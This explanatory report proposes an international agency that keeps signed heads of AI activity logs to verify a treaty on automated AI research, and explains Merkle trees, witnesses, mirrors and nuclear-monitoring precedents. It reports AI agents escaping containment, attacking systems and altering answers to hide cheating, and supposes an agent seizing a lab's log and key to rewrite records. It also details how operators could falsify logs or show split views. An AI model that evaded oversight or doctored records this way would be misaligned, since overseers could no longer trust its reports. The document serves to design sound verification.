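# An International Agency as Keeper of AI Activity Log Heads

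## What is a log head, and why might a treaty want someone else to keep it?

An activity log records what AI agents or AI chips did at a laboratory or data centre. It is append-only, meaning that new entries go at the end and nobody may change or remove old ones. A log head, which engineers call a checkpoint, is a short signed statement giving the number of entries in the log and one number that summarises them all. An international agency could collect these heads for the parties to a treaty restricting automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. The nearest models for such an agency are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the CTBTO, which monitors the nuclear test ban.

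No such agency exists for AI, and nobody appears to have published a full proposal for one. Engineers have run tamper-evident logs on the public internet for over a decade, and researchers have published several schemes for checking compliance with AI agreements, but combining them into this arrangement takes some inference.

### A log of four entries

The first tool is the hash function, which turns any piece of data, from a word to a whole library, into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two pieces of data that share a hash, although such pairs must exist. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes.

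The second tool is the digital signature. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but the signature is not evidence that the text is true.

A Merkle tree applies the hash function repeatedly until one hash remains, the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the version used in public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data, a single entry d has the root H(0 ‖ d). A longer list has the root H(1 ‖ root of the first k entries ‖ root of the rest), where k is the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries. The 0 and the 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

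Suppose a laboratory logs the chip-hours used by each of four jobs: 120, 450, 800 and 64. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function. It hashes an entry by multiplying it by 37, adding 11 and keeping the last three digits. It hashes a pair by adding three times the left number, seven times the right number and 1, then keeping the last three digits. The laboratory then changes the third job from 800 chip-hours to 80.

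| | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 120, 450, 800, 64 | 120, 450, 80, 64 |
| Hashes of the entries | 451, 661, 611, 379 | 451, 661, 971, 379 |
| Hashes of the pairs | 981, 487 | 981, 567 |
| Root | 353 | 913 |

The edit changes one entry's hash, then the hash of the pair above it, then the root. The left half of the tree stays the same. The toy function would not stop a real cheat, because an entry of 1,800 chip-hours has the same toy hash as an entry of 800, so a laboratory could log one and later show the other. Nobody knows how to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

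To make a log head, the operator writes down the log's size and root hash and signs them. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a public specification, sets the format at three lines: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. Its example head covers 20,852,163 entries in about 200 characters, including the signature. The specification recommends a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which would increase the head's size to about three kilobytes. The operator must never sign a head that is inconsistent with one it signed before.

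Two kinds of proof make heads useful. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log that a head summarises. An inspector who holds the root 353 and wants to check the 800-hour job needs two hashes from the laboratory: 379 for the neighbouring entry and 981 for the other pair. The inspector hashes 800 to get 611, combines that with 379 to get 487, then combines 487 with 981 on its left to get 353, which matches the root. Starting from 80 instead, the same steps give 913, which does not match.

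The inspector never sees the other three entries, which matters if they contain trade secrets. Short, guessable entries need a random number mixed in, or anyone could identify them by hashing guesses until one matches. The proofs stay small because the number of hashes rises with the logarithm of the log's size. A proof for the specimen log of nearly 21 million entries needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

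A consistency proof shows that a newer head only adds entries to an older one. Suppose a fifth job uses 200 chip-hours, its hash is 411, and the new root is 937. The proof is the single number 411. A checker who kept the old root, 353, combines it with 411 and gets 937. Because the new root is computed from the old one, the result matches only if the first four entries are unchanged. If the laboratory had cut the 800 entry to 80 before adding the fifth job, the new root would have been 617, and with a real hash function the laboratory could not have found a proof connecting 353 to 617.

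An old log of four entries is a convenient example because the new tree contains the whole old tree. Laurie and colleagues also give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. That proof has four hashes, two to rebuild the old root and two more to reach the new one. For a log that has grown to n entries, the proof has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

### How an operator rewrites the past

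All of this depends on the checker having kept the old head. Suppose nobody outside the laboratory kept it. The laboratory logs a job in March that the treaty forbids, then learns in September that inspectors are coming. It could replace the entry, recalculate the tree, sign new heads for every date since March and delete the old ones, all of which takes little computing for 20 million entries.

The inspectors then find a log in which every proof checks out. The proofs link heads to entries and to other heads, all of which the laboratory supplied. The signatures are also genuine, because the laboratory made them with its own key, and it can put any date on what it signs.

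A single old head held by an outsider is enough to defeat the plan. If another government had received the head of 31 March, the laboratory would have to show that the September log continues from it, and it could not. The outsider needs only the head for this, not the log. The laboratory can still rewrite anything logged after the last head it sent out, so monthly deposits leave up to a month of entries open to rewriting.

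The culprit could also be an AI agent. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents that had escaped containment in recent months, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, did not mention logs, but an agent that got hold of its laboratory's log and signing key could do everything the dishonest operator does above. The laboratory itself would therefore want an old head stored elsewhere.

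An operator that gives log heads to outsiders can still show different versions of the log to different parties, which is called a split view. For example, the laboratory could send one government the root 353 and another the root 913, each properly signed and each for a log of four entries. It could then maintain both logs and give each government valid consistency proofs for its own version, so neither government could detect the split alone.

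Laurie and colleagues concede that the operator of a certificate log can show inconsistent views, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to others. Relying on trust does not work for a treaty between rivals, because a party that trusted the laboratory would have little need for the log.

The remedy is to compare the two heads. Two signed heads with the same size but different roots prove to anyone with the public key that the operator signed conflicting versions of the log, unless the signing key was stolen. Governments could exchange heads to make this comparison, or the treaty could name a custodian to receive every head. The custodian could be a witness, which checks each new head against the last and signs it; a head archive, which only stores heads; or a mirror, which stores the entries as well.

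### Why a treaty would ask for logs

Automated AI research is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a data center doing forbidden work looks from outside much like one answering customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to sort workloads by outward signs such as power consumption when a state is trying to hide what it is running.

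One of their answers, published in November 2024, is "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks that the registry is correct, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its registry accounts for 7.1 million, it has to show that the remaining 100,000 are too few for a violation.

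To check the registry, the verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart cite Shavit's 2023 work for this idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the paper describes the same process, in which data centres log their chip activities for later auditing and somebody re-runs a fraction of them on mutually trusted hardware.

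The other two large schemes date from July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could, in its full form, be enough on its own. In the first, security features inside the chips make them log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Two more layers use devices outside the chips, namely taps on the network between them and sensors such as power meters. The last three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

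*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building one mutually verified data centre to run privacy-preserving checks. It gives logging less prominence than the other two do, but any check made after the fact needs some record.

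None of these schemes is ready to use. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their approaches need years of research first, and that mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues expect that, until substantial progress is made, states will be able to get around the layers that rely on chips and devices. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort.

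Log heads would matter mostly when a verifier samples the log. Suppose a laboratory has falsified 300 entries, and the verifier picks one entry in a hundred at random for re-running. If every false entry fails its re-run, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95 per cent, provided the laboratory fixed the log before the draw. If it can still edit the log afterwards, it can replace each false entry drawn with a harmless job of the right size that it has actually run, and the chance of detection falls towards zero. Sending the log head outside the laboratory before the draw prevents this. This argument is an inference from how the schemes work, and it seems the best reason for a treaty to cover log heads.

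A log of chip work would probably not be enough for a treaty on automated research. The schemes were developed for large training runs and large-scale use of chips, and Baker and colleagues cover only thousands of chips running for months. An AI agent that designs experiments or rewrites training code is using a finished model, and chip activity looks the same for this as for any other use of such a model. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover the use of finished models, and they call monitoring it critical to many policy goals. The log would therefore have to cover what the agents did as well as what the chips did, though this is again the report's own inference.

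A log head does not help detect work that nobody logged. In a known data centre, counting the chip-hours that logged work doesn't account for is meant to expose unlogged work. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem.

### The politics of an agency in late 2026

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting declared material to weapons. It reports breaches to the UN Security Council and also promotes civil nuclear power.

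The CTBTO, also in Vienna, monitors for nuclear explosions with about 300 seismic, acoustic and radioactivity stations worldwide. It passes the data to its member states, which judge for themselves whether a test took place. Its 1996 treaty has never entered into force, so a preparatory commission does this work for now.

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" tend to have something looser in mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for one at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The new organisation would coordinate risk assessment and transparency in the development of powerful systems, according to the Indian press as relayed in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026).

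In May, OpenAI backed a US-led AI body with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, says the body's work would likely include safety benchmarks, exchange of information about risks and vulnerabilities, coordinated policy on high-risk deployments, and a forum for rivals, but does not list inspection.

On 23 September 2026 France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where Altman, Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control are no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*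 (2026) describes the United States and China as still divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market.

China's position is warmer and vaguer. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity, cooperation and equal weight for development and security, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. A year earlier, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Neither statement commits China to letting an agency hold records from Chinese laboratories.

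尚 and 谭 report that Russia's deputy representative said states should decide on controls at the national level, and that dialogue must rest on consensus and involve only governments.

The Russian scholar Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, goes further. Speaking for himself in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He points to the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the ease with which the technology spreads into other systems. The last two are strong objections to policing AI in general. They are weaker against a treaty on large data centres, the case Harack and colleagues are hopeful about, but the secrecy objection still applies there in full.

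Smaller agreements look closer. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that UN week's developments, and Borenstein and Peltz mention talks between the two countries on a "notification mechanism" for incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight.

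As reported, none of these calls and proposals would have an agency keep log heads. Two of the company leaders at the Security Council came closest, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments. Delangue, whose company an autonomous AI agent had attacked in July, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. These traces are essentially activity logs, but he wanted them shared to defend against cyberattacks, and the report does not mention who would hold them or how anyone would know they were complete.

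## What exactly would the agency do with the heads?

An agency that receives log heads could serve as a witness, which checks and signs them, a head archive, which keeps them all, or a mirror, which also stores the log entries. One agency could do all three jobs, but a treaty would have to choose among them because they differ so much in cost and in what a laboratory has to hand over.

Engineers have already written public specifications for witnesses and mirrors, designed for the open internet, where log entries are usually public. Only the witness rules would carry over to a treaty almost unchanged.

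### Signing a new head

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes the exchange between a log operator and a witness. The witness starts with a list of the logs it serves and their public keys. Under a treaty, the list would contain the logs that the parties have declared.

For each new head, the laboratory sends the witness one message. It contains the entry count from the last head the witness signed (the "old size"), a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes, and the new head with the laboratory's signature. The limit should never matter, because 63 hashes are enough for a log of 2⁶² entries.

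For example, when the toy log grows from four jobs to five, the laboratory sends the old size (4), the proof (411) and the new head, which has the root 937. The agency's server has kept the old root, so it can check the proof and sign the new head. It would refuse a head with the root 617, which comes from the log with the edited third job.

The server answers a bad request with one of the web's standard error codes:

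| Problem with the request | Reply |
|---|---|
| The log is not on the witness's list | 404 |
| The head has no signature from a key registered for that log | 403 |
| The old size is larger than the new size | 400 |
| The old size is not that of the last head the witness signed | 409, with the correct size |
| The sizes are equal but the roots differ | 409 |
| The consistency proof fails | 422 |

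Some of these are trivial. A wrong old size may only mean that the laboratory missed an earlier reply, so the witness sends the correct size and the laboratory tries again. Equal sizes with different roots are the most serious case, because the laboratory has signed two versions of its history. A failed consistency proof is harder to interpret. The laboratory may have sent the wrong hashes by mistake, and the failure shows misconduct only if the laboratory can never send the right ones. The protocol allows a witness to record a correctly signed head that fails this check, as possible proof of misbehaviour. A treaty should require witnesses to record such heads, since they are the ones the parties will most want to see.

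If the head passes, the witness must save it before replying, and the check and the save must be one indivisible step. In the specification's example, two requests arrive together, one for a head of N entries and one for a head of N + K. The witness checks the smaller head, then checks, saves and signs the larger one, and then saves and signs the smaller. Its saved record is now missing the last K entries it signed, so it would accept different entries in their place. A laboratory that could cause this on purpose could get two different histories signed.

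The witness must date the signature it returns, called the cosignature. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a project that builds transparency logs, describes an attack that works when cosignatures are undated. The log operator keeps giving a monitor, someone who checks the log for trouble, the same old head, or feeds it new heads very slowly, while ordinary users get the latest. The operator then adds a malicious entry, which users accept and the monitor doesn't see. Neither the operator nor the witness has signed anything false, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. If cosignatures are dated, a government can see that its newest head is three weeks old and ask why.

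The protocol does not yet specify how monitors obtain heads, which matters for a treaty. That section is still a placeholder, with a note that the mechanism is under discussion. An agency could simply send every head it signs to every party.

### What the agency's signature would mean

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines a dated cosignature as a statement that, at the given time, the largest consistent version of the log the signer had seen had a particular root. Politicians and journalists would probably read more into it than that.

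Niels Möller, writing on Sigsum's mailing list, breaks the witness's statement into three claims: the witness has seen this version of the log, it has seen no newer one as of the date given, and this version includes every entry the witness has ever cosigned for that log. Möller finds it confusing to add that the witness vouches for the log as append-only, because a witness can attest only to what it has seen. But an outsider with two cosignatures from the same witness can conclude that every entry under the earlier one is still in the log under the later one. Möller thinks that, for someone deciding whether to rely on an entry, the log's history matters less than the assurance that later attempts to erase the entry will be noticed.

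The cosignature covers the log's name, size and root. The specification allows extra lines in a head, but the witness does not vouch for them, and the newer signature format leaves them out of the signed text. If negotiators want laboratories to declare something regularly, such as total chip-hours, the laboratories will have to put the declaration in a log entry.

### Keeping every head

A witness has to keep only the latest head of each log. That head covers every earlier entry, so it is enough to detect changes to them. Keeping the old heads as well would be an extra duty, and there are good reasons for the treaty to require it.

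Suppose a government received a head directly from a laboratory last Tuesday and wants to know whether the agency saw the same log. The witness protocol checks the laboratory's signature on a head but not the identity of the sender, so the government can submit the head without going through the laboratory. But the log has grown since Tuesday, and a witness that stores only today's head has to reject a head for a smaller log. An archive would have Tuesday's heads. If one of them has the same size as the government's, comparing their roots shows whether the agency saw the same log. Otherwise, the laboratory has to supply a consistency proof.

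Old heads also help inspectors find what a laboratory altered. If a log no longer matches its latest head, inspectors can recompute the root at earlier sizes and compare each result with the archived head of that size. The roots match until the log includes the first altered entry, and differ from then on. At one head a minute, a year's archive for one log has 525,600 heads, and inspectors can find the minute in which that entry was logged in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range.

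The closest thing to a specification for this arrangement is *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an August 2026 first draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It covers organisations that produce thousands of private records a day, including receipts for what agents did. The organisation keeps the records and shares only the heads. The draft may change a good deal.

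Mih wants witnesses to keep all heads because signing keys get stolen. A thief with the laboratory's key can sign false heads but cannot change the history that witnesses already hold. Old heads also limit backdating. A laboratory can write any date inside an entry, but if an entry dated March first appears under a September head, it was not in the log in August. The laboratory can backdate an entry by at most the interval between heads plus the time the witness takes to sign.

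A laboratory must declare the longest gap it will leave between heads, as Mih's rules require of any organisation that publishes them. If it has promised one head a minute, the agency has reason to investigate an hour of silence. Without that promise, the laboratory could simply have had nothing to log. The laboratory should also log each record when it produces it, because no later check will find records left out of a batch assembled at the end of the month. A witness run by the organisation itself does not count, and by the same reasoning, a witness run by the monitored state would do little to reassure its rivals.

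One of Mih's rules looks too strict for a treaty. Each head includes the size and root of the one before it. If these do not match the last head the witness accepted, the witness must treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. A head lost in transmission would then put an honest laboratory under suspicion as soon as the next head arrived. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. But if any anomaly can pass for a malfunction, cheating becomes less risky. A better rule might have the agency name the last head it holds and give the laboratory a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to supply the missing heads and proofs. The agency would report a failure to the parties only after that deadline.

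Heads reveal a little about a laboratory's activity, because each one gives the number of entries in the log. A rival who sees a new head every minute can chart how busy the laboratory's agents are from minute to minute. Mih allows padding the log with dummy entries to hide this, but does not define a scheme for it.

### Storing the entries as well

*Transparency Log Mirrors* describes a mirror, a server that signs a head only after it has stored every entry the head covers. The laboratory first sends the head and a consistency proof, as it would to a witness, and the mirror marks the head as pending. The laboratory then uploads the new entries in packages of up to 256. Each package includes a short proof that it belongs to the pending head, so the mirror can check and save it on arrival, and an interrupted upload can resume where it stopped.

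The mirror's signature therefore means what an ordinary cosignature means, and also that the mirror has stored the entries durably and made them accessible. An agency that was both witness and mirror would have to sign under two names, so that the parties could tell whether it had only checked a head or had also stored the entries. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for website certificates, also requires a separate identity for each role and recommends a separate key.

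The word "accessible" creates a difficulty, because under the specification a mirror serves its copy of the log to the public. For an AI laboratory's activity log, this would mean publishing trade secrets and quite possibly dangerous research. The treaty would need a narrower promise, for example that the agency's inspectors can read an entry after an agreed procedure. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a signer attach further statements to a key, provided that the statements do not conflict with the signature's basic meaning and that those who rely on the key know what the statements are. The parties could therefore define a signature for a mirror that is closed to the public without inventing a new format.

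The treaty would also need a rule on deletion. The specification allows a mirror to discard old entries only under a retention policy, which can require the mirror to keep them longer than the laboratory does. If the treaty adopted the specification without such a policy, the agency would have to keep everything forever.

### What the parties could prove afterwards

A dispute might begin because the laboratory altered an entry, destroyed its log, or never logged the forbidden act.

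| What the agency holds | Altered entry | Destroyed log | Act never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest head (witness) | The altered entry does not fit the head | The number of lost entries, but not their contents | Nothing |
| All heads (head archive) | Also roughly when the laboratory logged the original | Also how the log grew up to the loss | Nothing |
| Heads and entries (mirror) | The original entry | Every entry up to the last completed upload | No direct evidence |

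Somebody has to look for this evidence. Consistency proofs contain only hashes, so a laboratory can delete the text of an entry, keep its hash and continue to submit heads that pass every check. It could even delete the whole log, keep a few dozen hashes and still submit passing heads for years. An agency that held only heads would not find out until somebody asked to see an entry.

So someone has to request log entries regularly and at random. If one entry in a thousand is missing, 3,000 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing entry. If only one entry among billions is missing, random requests will not find it, and inspectors need a lead, such as a tip from an employee.

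If a log is gone, the head still prevents the laboratory from claiming that it held little. If the last head covered 40 billion entries, the laboratory must produce that many for the inspectors. The head cannot show whether the entries were lost by accident or deleted on purpose. Under Cankaya's draft, a laboratory that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge outright. This strictness seems right for a treaty, because if a missing log counted for less than an incriminating one, a laboratory with an incriminating log would have a reason to delete it before an inspection.

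The serious weakness is in the last column of the table. Mih admits that a log can't show whether its entries are true, and calls a flawless log of false records "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". A log also can't show that the organisation logged everything it did, or that it has no second log. A mirror might give analysts some indirect clues that heads would not. For instance, an agent's logged plan could mention a result that no logged experiment produced.

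### Gigabytes or petabytes

The difference in storage between keeping heads and keeping entries is easy to estimate, though all the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose the treaty covers 30 logs, and each produces one head a minute with two signatures, the laboratory's and the agency's. Both use ML-DSA-44, the quantum-resistant method that the specifications recommend. Each signature is 2,420 bytes, or about 3.2 KB once it is written out as text with a date and a key label. A head with two signatures therefore needs between 6 and 7 KB, rounded up here to 7 KB.

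Thirty logs then produce 15.8 million heads a year, or 110 GB, which would fit on a memory card. The agency could also keep the consistency proofs, so that anyone could re-check the chain of heads without the laboratory's help. The proofs would add at most 40 hashes per head in the first year, or about 20 GB, if the logs grow at the rate assumed below.

Suppose each log gains a billion entries a day, at 1 KB each. A mirror of all 30 would take in 30 TB a day, about 100,000 times the volume of the heads, and would reach 11 petabytes (11,000 TB) in a year. It would need a constant 2.8 gigabits a second of bandwidth. Large data centres handle this much, so cost alone would not rule it out. But a 1 KB entry has room only for which agent did what, when and to which files, and not for the full traces that Delangue asked the Security Council to consider, which could be many times longer.

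### Secrets that may not leave the building

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to a mirror than storage is. Naci Cankaya works on AI verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya's draft, quoted above, is a design for rival states that do not trust each other's chips, software or inspectors. One of its basic rules is that confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

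In Cankaya's design, devices called taps sit on the network links into and out of a group of AI servers and hash all the traffic. Only the hashes go to the verifier, over an optical fibre that is split so that the laboratory sees exactly what the verifier sees. The laboratory keeps the traffic itself or the means to reproduce it.

Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The laboratory feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own site, which includes at least three machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. These machines confirm that the data fits the hashes, re-run the AI work and screen it for violations. A verdict leaves the site only if the machines' results match, and by default it contains little more than the hashes that were checked.

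This deals with unlogged work better than a log the laboratory writes itself, because a tap hashes whatever crosses the link and the laboratory can't choose what to leave out. It works only for servers behind a tap, and only if guards and inspectors make sure there is no other way in or out. Cankaya treats this physical security as a precondition, and a host government would have to agree to it.

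The draft leaves a gap that an agency could fill. Cankaya asks where the verifier should be, and whether the taps should sign the roots of hash trees so that the laboratory can't drop some hashes before they reach the verifier. Those signed roots would effectively be log heads, and somebody would have to keep them. One of the draft's sample treaty rules requires developers to commit hashes of their models and training data to "at least one independent governing body". The rule doesn't name an agency, but the role it describes is close to a custodian's.

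A state would refuse to let the agency keep an encrypted mirror at its headquarters because the encryption might later be broken. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. An encrypted mirror would collect the data for them. A good cipher with a key that never left the laboratory would be much safer than the methods now in doubt, but the laboratory's government would still be relying on the cipher to protect decades of secrets. An off-site mirror of full entries therefore looks unrealistic for a treaty between rivals, but two weaker versions might be acceptable.

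The agency could copy only the hashes of the entries and leave the entries where they are. At 32 bytes per hash, the example above would require just under 1 TB of storage a day, or 350 TB a year. This is consistent with Cankaya's rule, since the verifier in that design already stores all the hashes. In Mih's design, the log entries are usually hashes of records kept in separate storage, so even a full copy of such a log would contain no secret text. Short, guessable records would still need random numbers mixed in before hashing.

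With the hashes, the agency could compute every root and every proof without asking the laboratory. This would matter most to whistleblowers. If an employee brought the agency a copy of one incriminating entry and its random number, the agency could immediately confirm that the laboratory had logged exactly that entry, and use its archive of heads to find the minute it was logged. If the agency held only the heads, it would need an inclusion proof, which the employee might not have and the laboratory would be reluctant to provide. Even with the hashes, the agency could not recover an entry that nobody had copied.

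The agency could also discard some old hashes. Benjamin and colleagues describe how a log can drop old entries, replace whole branches of the tree with the single hash at the top of each, and still support every proof about the entries that remain. To prove anything about an individual entry in a discarded branch, the agency would then need the missing hashes from whoever still held them.

The second option is a sealed mirror at the laboratory's site. The agency would own the storage machines, the laboratory would upload entries to them, and only signed heads would leave the building. Each site would need 1 TB of storage a day, or 365 TB a year, which is 13 hard drives of 30 TB each, not counting spare copies. If the upload link were the only access to the machines, neither a dishonest manager nor an AI agent in control of the laboratory's systems could delete these records. A state could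 still seize the machines or burn down the building, but it would have to do so openly, and the heads stored abroad would show how much was missing.

The laboratory would want to be sure that the agency's machine was not also a transmitter. Cankaya's parts list includes one-way links and optical splitters, which would let the laboratory watch everything the machine sent out. Both sides could inspect these parts because they contain no chips. Seals on the case would also help, though Cankaya does not rely on them alone.

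The best arrangement may be for the agency to hold the heads and hashes while the entries stay in a sealed mirror on site. The agency could then check any entry that surfaces, and the text would be safe from everyone except the state that controls the site. This is an inference from the separate designs, none of which proposes the combination.

### When a signature scheme breaks

A treaty archive may have to serve as evidence for decades, and some signature schemes are broken sooner. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The result affected no system in production.

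In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the official US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, were unaffected. Three days earlier, Valsorda had inferred from the National Security Agency's advice that a widely used family of methods was probably broken or much weaker than thought. That family includes Ed25519, the older of the two signature types in *Transparency Log Cosignatures*. Valsorda thinks ML-DSA is fine. A treaty drafted now would specify ML-DSA, but if the agency had started a few years ago with Ed25519, its archive would be full of doubtful signatures.

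Such an archive would still be very useful if the hash function remained secure. Suppose the signature scheme fails in 2030. Anyone could then forge a head with any date and the agency's cosignature. The laboratory could alter an entry from 2028, recalculate the tree and forge a matching head for that year. No one could tell from the signatures which head was the original.

But the agency and, say, four governments each stored the original head in 2028. Its root still matches the original entries, and nobody can find other entries that match it, because this depends only on the hash function. To defend the altered version, the laboratory would have to argue that all five swapped their copies after the scheme failed. That would be much easier to argue if the agency had held the only copy. The evidence now comes from several parties having stored the same number before anyone could forge it.

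The agency could strengthen its archive with little effort by putting the 43,200 heads it receives each day into a hash tree of its own and sending the root to every party, including the monitored states. The root is 32 bytes long, short enough to print on a sheet of paper. The agency could not then change its archive unnoticed, and a monitored state would have trouble disowning a head covered by a root in its own files. As soon as a signature scheme came under suspicion, the agency could also sign the whole archive again with a better one.

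A failure of the hash function would do more damage, because the signatures cover only hashes. The first practical attack would probably let a laboratory prepare two records with the same hash, log one and show the other later. Finding a substitute for a record it had logged honestly would be harder. The log would have to move to a new hash function, and every entry would have to be hashed again. A sealed mirror could do this itself. An agency that held only heads would have no entries to hash, so it would have to watch the laboratory do the work, which would need to be finished before the old function was broken.

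## How do international bodies keep monitoring data today?

The CTBTO and the IAEA both receive signed data from equipment inside the states they monitor and keep it in Vienna. The CTBTO passes all of it to its members and leaves them to decide what it means, while the IAEA shows its members almost none of it and tells them what it has concluded.

International agencies rely on remote equipment much more than states do when states inspect one another. AMC Insights (2026), a brief from Uppsala University, puts the difference at eight or nine times in its dataset of treaties. Collecting log heads remotely would therefore be fairly ordinary work for an international agency, though the data would be unusual.

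### From the station to Vienna

The CTBTO's planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had been certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Under the test-ban treaty, reproduced in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the state responsible for a station owns and runs it. Russia therefore runs the network's seismic station at Norilsk, in northern Russia, which might record a Russian test. The secretariat has authority over the network as a whole and may visit a station to check its equipment and links.

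Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) point out in *Putting the CTBT into practice* that most events of interest would register at several stations, usually in different countries. Russia could tamper with the station at Norilsk, but to hide an event it would also have to suppress the data from the stations in Norway and Kazakhstan.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how a station signs its data before sending it. A security token at the station generates the secret key internally, so nobody has to carry a key to the site. The station divides its readings into short frames and attaches a signature to each. The equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that detects intrusion, and the station sends the state of the switch to Vienna with the data. Commands sent to the station, such as those to recalibrate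 a sensor or change a key, also need signatures.

The International Data Centre in Vienna checks the signature on each frame of station data and, when looking for explosions, ignores any frame that fails. It can do so because other stations will have recorded the same tremor. No other log records the same activity as an AI laboratory's, which is one more reason for an agency to keep log heads that fail its checks.

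A signature also can't show that somebody has tampered with the sensor itself. To detect this, Sandia National Laboratories list a second safeguard, in which analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the other stations. The closest equivalents for an activity log would be power meters and taps on the AI laboratory's computer network, which are much cruder checks on what an agent did.

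Log heads also have an advantage over the CTBTO's signatures, because each signature covers only one frame, whereas a log head covers the whole history. If a host state got the token to sign an altered frame from years ago, the signature would be valid, and only the copies already in Vienna and elsewhere would contradict it. A seismometer produces readings at a steady rate, so a missing minute leaves a visible gap, but a laboratory's log entries come at irregular times, and without the hash tree nobody could tell that one was missing.

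### Why the stations use public keys

Gustavus Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) summarizes nearly two decades of work on treaty data by engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons assumed that the host and the monitor distrust each other and are both ready to cheat.

The older way to authenticate data used one secret key, shared between the sensor and whoever checked its records. Anyone who could check a record with that key could also forge one. An American monitor with the key to a Soviet station could have forged a record of a Soviet test, and a third country would have had no way to tell whether the station or the monitor had made it.

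Simmons proposed chaining together two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant had to trust only the part it supplied. Forging a record undetected would then require all the parties to collude. Everyone could still read the data, and an outside arbiter could be convinced that it was genuine.

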